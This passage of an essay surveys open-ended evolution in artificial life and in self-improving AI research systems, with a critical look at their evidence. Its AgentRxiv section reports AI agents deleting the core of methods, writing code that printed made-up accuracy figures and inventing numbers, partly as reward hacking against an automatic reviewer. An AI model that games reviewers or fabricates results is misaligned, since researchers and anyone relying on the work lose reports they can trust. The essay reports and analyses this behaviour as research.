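### Tierra, Avida and Geb

In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1992, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. Evolution soon produced shorter programs, which needed less time to copy, and parasites, which used other programs' copying code instead of carrying their own. Ray hadn't designed the parasites, so they were a real invention. But little new appeared afterwards, and researchers don't generally count Tierra as open-ended. One likely reason is that a program had to do little except copy itself, which gave short programs an advantage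 over complicated ones.

Avida, which Tierra inspired, gives extra processor time to programs that perform certain computations. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to show that complex behaviour can evolve from simpler behaviour, which is good evidence that stepping stones matter. But people had chosen which computations to reward, so they had supplied many of the stepping stones themselves. Once a program could perform all the rewarded computations, no new computation would earn it more processor time.

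Geb is a two-dimensional world whose agents process and transform their surroundings. In 2001, Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* that Geb's evolution was unbounded according to the activity statistics, which made Geb the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. He thought it prudent to look for weaknesses in the test, and he identified two. His main criticism was of how it corrected for chance in artificial systems. He changed that correction, and Geb passed again, as he described in *Improving and still passing the ALife test*.

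Soros and Stanley wrote in 2014 that Geb was still the only artificial system to have passed. They accepted the result but questioned its significance, because unbounded adaptation may not lead to the explosion of complexity seen in nature. Doubts about the statistics were older than Geb's result, and Channon shared some of them, so Soros and Stanley weren't simply changing the standard after Geb had met it. Geb's pass is good evidence that its agents kept adapting in ways that chance doesn't explain, but weaker evidence that they would have kept inventing.

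### Four conditions and one experiment

Instead of measuring open-endedness from the outside, Soros and Stanley asked what a world needs in order to produce it. They proposed four necessary conditions and left open whether these are enough:

1. **A minimal criterion.** An individual has to do something non-trivial before it can reproduce, so evolution can't fall back to trivial forms. The first individual has to meet the criterion too.
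2. **New opportunities.** New individuals have to create new ways for others to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. **Choice.** Individuals have to decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. **Room to grow.** The way the system represents individuals can't limit their size or complexity.

The list doesn't include competition or a fitness score. Soros and Stanley think ranking individuals risks blocking promising paths, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others.

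They built a world called Chromaria to test the conditions. Each creature starts in the centre and looks for a place to plant itself, guided by a neural network. It gets one attempt, which succeeds if the colours around it are close enough to its own. Every creature that succeeds eventually reproduces. Its body stays where it planted, so a creature with new colours creates a new place where others can plant themselves.

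Soros and Stanley removed only one of the four conditions, new opportunities, by preventing the creatures from sensing one another. They used two worlds with borders of different colours and did five normal and five altered runs in each, all lasting 50,000 reproductions. The table shows how much the creatures' positions varied as they moved.

| World | Normal | Creatures can't sense one another |
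|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue border | 1,273 | 380 |
| Magenta and blue border | 1,579 | 625 |

Both differences were statistically significant. In the normal runs, the population spread out and new colours appeared. In the altered runs, it never grew much beyond its starting state.

The result isn't very surprising, since creatures that can't sense one another can plant only where the original background matches them. It shows that new opportunities matter in Chromaria, but not that the other three conditions are necessary or that the normal runs would have kept producing new behaviour. Runs in the magenta world also tended to end with a ring of mostly black creatures around the centre, so someone who had watched one run could have predicted part of the next. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) describes a broader set of Chromaria experiments designed to test the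 conditions.

### Bacteria that keep gaining

Artificial systems have run for a short time compared with life on Earth, so bacteria evolving in a laboratory are a fairer comparison. Lenski's group has kept populations of *E. coli* in the same conditions for tens of thousands of generations. The group freezes samples along the way, then revives old bacteria and grows them in competition with their descendants. This gives a measure of fitness with no maximum score.

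The gains shrank over time, as they do in self-improvement loops. The question was whether fitness was approaching a limit. Two simple curves represent the alternatives, where t is the number of generations and a and b are constants:

With a ceiling: fitness = 1 + at/(t + b)

Without a ceiling: fitness = (1 + bt)^a

The curve without a ceiling fitted the measurements better. If a were 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in generations late in the experiment would multiply fitness by about 1.26. The curve can't hold forever, because a bacterium can't divide infinitely fast. But the experiment is good evidence that improvement in a constant environment can continue long after the gains have become small.

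Bedau and colleagues suggested in 1998 that limits of space and time might keep the adaptive activity of bacteria in a laboratory vessel bounded. The later result from Lenski's group doesn't contradict them, because Bedau and colleagues counted new adaptations that last, while Lenski's group measured how well the bacteria compete. Fitness that grew as the 0.1 power of time would also count as bounded under Bedau and colleagues' definition of "unbounded".

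A system can have endless gains in ability without endless novelty, or the reverse. The program that computes ever more digits of π keeps improving, but it never surprises an observer who knows the formula. In Chromaria, new kinds of creature appeared, but they didn't have to be better at anything than earlier ones. A self-improving AI system would need gains in ability, and probably novelty too, because any one kind of improvement tends to run out.

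### Language-model systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets some of Soros and Stanley's conditions. Its rule that new agents must still be able to edit code is a reasonable minimal criterion, and an agent's code can grow without any fixed limit. Agents have some choice, since they decide how to change themselves, but they don't choose their tasks. The system most clearly fails the condition on new opportunities, because an agent's descendants face the same benchmark however good the agent becomes. By Soros and Stanley's hypothesis, the system therefore can't be open-ended.

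*Hyperagents* has the same gap and lists its fixed set of tasks first among the limits on unbounded progress. It suggests generating new tasks as the agents improve. OMNI-EPIC already does this for simulated robots, though its agents don't rewrite themselves. *Hyperagents* also reports preliminary work on letting the system change how it chooses parents.

Yu and colleagues describe their system for designing optimisation algorithms as open-ended, and they call *Hyperagents* fully open-ended, which is more than *Hyperagents* claims for itself. Their own main runs lasted 100 steps. They score an algorithm by how much of the distance from its starting point to the best possible solution it covers:

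score = (starting value − final value) / (starting value − best possible value)

No algorithm can score more than 1. The system might keep inventing new algorithms, but this measure couldn't register an endless gain.

Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover ran longer, for more than 200 rounds, but it wrote new problems only to help it prove a fixed list of statements. If it had proved every statement on the list, it would have had no more problems to write.

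None of these projects reports the measurement that Hughes and colleagues' definition requires, though it wouldn't be hard to make. Researchers could take a finished run of 200 rounds, show an observer the first 50 changes the agents made to themselves, and ask the observer to predict the changes in later rounds. The observer would predict again after seeing 100 changes and after seeing 150. If the run was open-ended for that observer, later changes would be harder to predict than earlier ones, and the predictions would improve as the observer saw more of the run. The observer could be a person or another language model, since Hughes and colleagues suggest both as judges of novelty.

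The result would probably depend on the observer. Many of the changes described in earlier sections, such as better editing tools, repeated attempts and notes on past results, are standard practice among people who build agents. An experienced engineer might find little in the later rounds surprising, while someone new to programming could be surprised by the whole run and learn from it.

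## What could a community of AI researchers supply that a single loop lacks?

A community of AI researchers could share records, try more varied ideas and check one another's results. In small experiments, agents that used one another's work improved further than agents that worked alone. But people chose the goals of those experiments, and in one, people also had to check for invented results. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so a thousand of them may contribute only as much as a few independent researchers.

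The case for communities comes from human science. Individual lines of research often stop producing new results, but science as a whole has kept advancing for centuries. One explanation is that it consists of many partly independent groups, which pose new questions, keep records, check one another's claims and settle disputes by experiment. If that is right, a population of AI researchers might keep improving after a single loop has levelled off.

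The experiments so far mostly test shared records, and a few test whether varied ideas help. None of the experiments described here tests whether agents can keep finding questions worth answering, or has agents replicate one another's findings.

### Sharing between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent learns only from its own line of ancestors, so a useful tool invented in one branch can't reach another. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, removed this barrier. In each round, their system ranks the agents in its archive by

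score = performance × √novelty

An agent's novelty is high when it solves different problems from the four agents most like it. An agent that solves 60% of problems with a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15 and ranks higher. The top two agents form a group. Each contributes its past code changes and a full record of its attempt at a problem it failed to solve. Both agents read everything in this pool, then each rewrites its own code.

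Each method produced about 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent from the groups solved 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Both methods switched to a stronger model partway through. The switch explains some of the rise from the starting score of 20.0% on SWE-bench, but not the difference between the methods.

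The SWE-bench comparison is inexact because the two agents seem to have been tested on different sets of problems. A score of 56.7% matches 34 problems out of 60 but no whole number out of the full 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. Chance alone also typically shifts a score on 60 problems by about 6 percentage points. Both Polyglot scores fit a set of 60, where they differ by 12 problems.

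Weng and colleagues didn't test a version of their system with only the sharing removed. The closest comparison is with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it also differs in selecting one parent at a time. Better evidence comes from nine tools that Weng and colleagues traced through both runs. The best agent from the group run had eight of them, and the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine run had five. The Darwin Gödel Machine run had discovered the other four too, but in branches that didn't lead to its best agent.

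The best group agent also has 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for its rival. This is weaker evidence, because an agent with two parents accumulates ancestors faster whether or not it learns anything from them.

In another test, one agent's code contained a planted bug. An agent paired with a partner whose code worked needed 1.4 rounds on average to fix the bug, while an agent on its own needed 5. The partner's code made this fairly easy by showing what a working version looked like. Checking a new research result is harder because there is usually no correct version to compare it with.

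### Laboratories that read one another's papers

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built something closer to a scientific community. Their AI laboratories are teams of agents that read papers, plan experiments, write and run code, and report the results in an archive that other laboratories can search. People set the goal of finding prompting techniques that raise the model GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

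The model solved 70.2% of the problems without any new technique. A laboratory that could read its own earlier papers reached 78.2% after writing 40. When Schmidgall and Moor removed that access, the best accuracy levelled off below 74% after about ten papers.

The isolated laboratory may not have improved at all. If 40 techniques were no better than the baseline and their scores varied independently, the best would still score about 74.6% by luck. Luck is much less likely to explain 78.2%, especially as the winning technique also helped on other tests. For example, it raised accuracy on a set of medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. The technique combines several lines of reasoning, and Schmidgall and Moor say their best discoveries were mostly variations on existing methods.

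Three laboratories that shared their papers reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers in total and cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers per laboratory, the three wrote about 21, so working in parallel saved time but barely reduced the number of papers needed. A fairer test of whether a community does better would compare the three with one laboratory that also writes 120 papers.

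Some of the papers contained false results. When code failed, the agents' repair tool sometimes deleted the central part of a method, or wrote code that printed realistic accuracy figures without running the experiment. The agents also sometimes invented numbers while writing the paper. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that this was partly reward hacking, because an automatic reviewer chose the best draft and probably favoured higher results. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figures.

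Shared records make such errors more damaging. Each new paper drew on five earlier ones from the archive. If 10% of papers contained a false result, a new paper would have a 41% chance of drawing on at least one of them. A community therefore needs better checking than an isolated laboratory, and in this experiment people did the checking that mattered.

### Do varied ideas help?

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,000 attempts at machine learning competitions. For the first few ideas in each attempt, the researchers recorded which kind of model the agent planned to train, and measured variety by entropy. Agents with more varied plans tended to win more medals. *FML-bench* (2025) similarly found that agents that explored more widely tended to do better on research tasks.

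Stronger agents might simply have more ideas, so Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They told some agents to propose similar ideas and left others with their usual instructions to vary them. The agents told to propose similar ideas tried at most two kinds of model on 70% of tasks, compared with 40% for the others. The share of their attempts that won a medal was 6.9 percentage points lower with one scaffold and 8.4 points lower with the other.

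About half of that loss came from two competitions in which the less varied agents kept trying to use the same model, T5, and kept running out of time. The other agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they also tried other approaches. Variety helped here because it gave the agents a plan they could carry out, and this benefit may shrink as agents become better programmers. The experiment only reduced variety below its normal level, so it doesn't show that raising it above that level would help.

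### How many researchers are a thousand copies?

Self-training can narrow the range of a single model's answers, and different models may also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of different models may not provide real diversity.

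Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request will always be somewhat alike. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, their similarity was above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, changing the prompt made answers more varied, and nobody had measured how varied people's answers would be.

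Metaphors are also very different from research plans. Product ideas, the subject of *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), are a closer comparison. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas. When an agent repeatedly refined its ideas to make them bolder, they became much more alike. Variety stayed high when a person picked the problem and the AI proposed the solution.

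Because the copies are so alike, running more of them is like giving one agent more attempts. It helps find ideas that the model produces occasionally, but adds little when the model almost never produces the idea.

Copies are less useful for checking. Suppose *n* reviewers score a paper, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. Their average score is then as reliable as that of

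*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reviewers provide about as much information as two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for AI researchers, but copies with the same weights, instructions and evidence probably share many errors.

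*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each made research ideas more diverse, though GPT-4 was the only judge of the ideas' quality. However, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites work in which the way agents interacted made them settle on similar ideas too early.

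Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recursive improvement needs diverse input, which agents with the same training lack. This is a good objection to a closed group of copies, but a weaker one to copies that run different experiments. An agent that has spent a month on a failed approach has evidence that the other copies don't. Experiments could therefore make copies more independent over time, if the agents keep separate records and don't all choose the same experiments.

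### Does AI narrow human science?

Human researchers who use AI may also crowd into the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But in the samples they compared, papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower. The scientists who followed up on those papers also engaged with each other 22% less. This is probably because AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful.

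This is a warning about where AI researchers might concentrate, but it doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and a narrow group of papers can add to a field without replacing anything. Most of the AI-assisted papers also used older kinds of AI, and the study left out computer science and mathematics.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and more highly cited, though this depended on how researchers used it. This could be consistent with the finding that such papers collectively cover less ground, because each paper can still combine ideas in a new way.

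### How much should researchers share?

If agents share everything immediately, they may all follow the same early success. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, found this problem in people. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to cure an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients. The best cures required two separate intermediate discoveries.

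In the fully connected groups, everyone could see everyone else's solutions. *Collective minds* describes the partly connected groups as three pairs that exchanged members twice during the experiment. No fully connected group found the most complex cures, but 58% of participants in the partly connected groups did, according to Arizona State University's *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016).

Derex explained that people in the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing well, so their solutions soon became similar. If someone made one of the two discoveries early, the others tended to build on it and never found the second. Separate pairs could make different discoveries, and exchanging members brought those discoveries together.

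The task favoured separation because it required combining two lines of work. Separation has costs too, since isolated groups repeat one another's mistakes and can't combine what they find. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, concluded that an intermediate degree of separation works best. The modelling study *Cultural selection shapes network structure* found a related trade-off, in which more connected groups became more skilled but kept fewer different skills.

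AgentRxiv resembles the fully connected groups, because every paper was available to every laboratory at once. Sharing helped there, perhaps because each prompting technique could build on the last. To find the best amount of sharing, researchers could give several sets of laboratories the same budget but vary whether the laboratories in each set read one another's papers immediately, after every ten papers, or never. They would need to include a problem whose solution combines separate discoveries, since a problem that rewards small improvements to one method would favour immediate sharing.

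### What still comes from outside

People still choose the questions that AI research systems work on. Schmidgall and Moor gave every laboratory the same goal, and Weng and colleagues gave every agent the same benchmarks. When current systems choose their own research, they seem to propose safe projects. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found that the idea-generating stages of automated research systems produced the most feasible proposals it measured. The proposals from one of these systems, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, were also the least original. An archive of past papers can help an agent avoid repeating work, but it doesn't show which unanswered question matters most.

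An agent's access to experiments depends on the subject. In much of machine learning, the experiment is a program, so an agent can run it. In biology, someone has to do the laboratory work. Schmidgall and Moor describe Virtual Lab, a system in which agents and human scientists designed small antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratory tests gave promising results. Without such tests, adding agents could only have produced more untested designs.

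Replication looks easier to add. An AgentRxiv paper cost about $3 on average, so having a second laboratory repeat every experiment would add roughly $3 per paper. The second laboratory would have to write its own code from the paper's description, because rerunning code that prints made-up results would only reproduce them. It should preferably use a different model, which is less likely to make the same mistakes. Someone would still have to decide what to do when the two laboratories disagreed.

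Hardware is a harder constraint, because extra AI researchers still need computers for their experiments. In human science, funding bodies move money from exhausted lines of work to promising ones. In AgentRxiv, each laboratory wrote all 40 of its papers on the same goal, regardless of how much the later ones added. To manage its own budget, a community of agents would need to recognise when a question is no longer worth funding, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did badly even for a single project.
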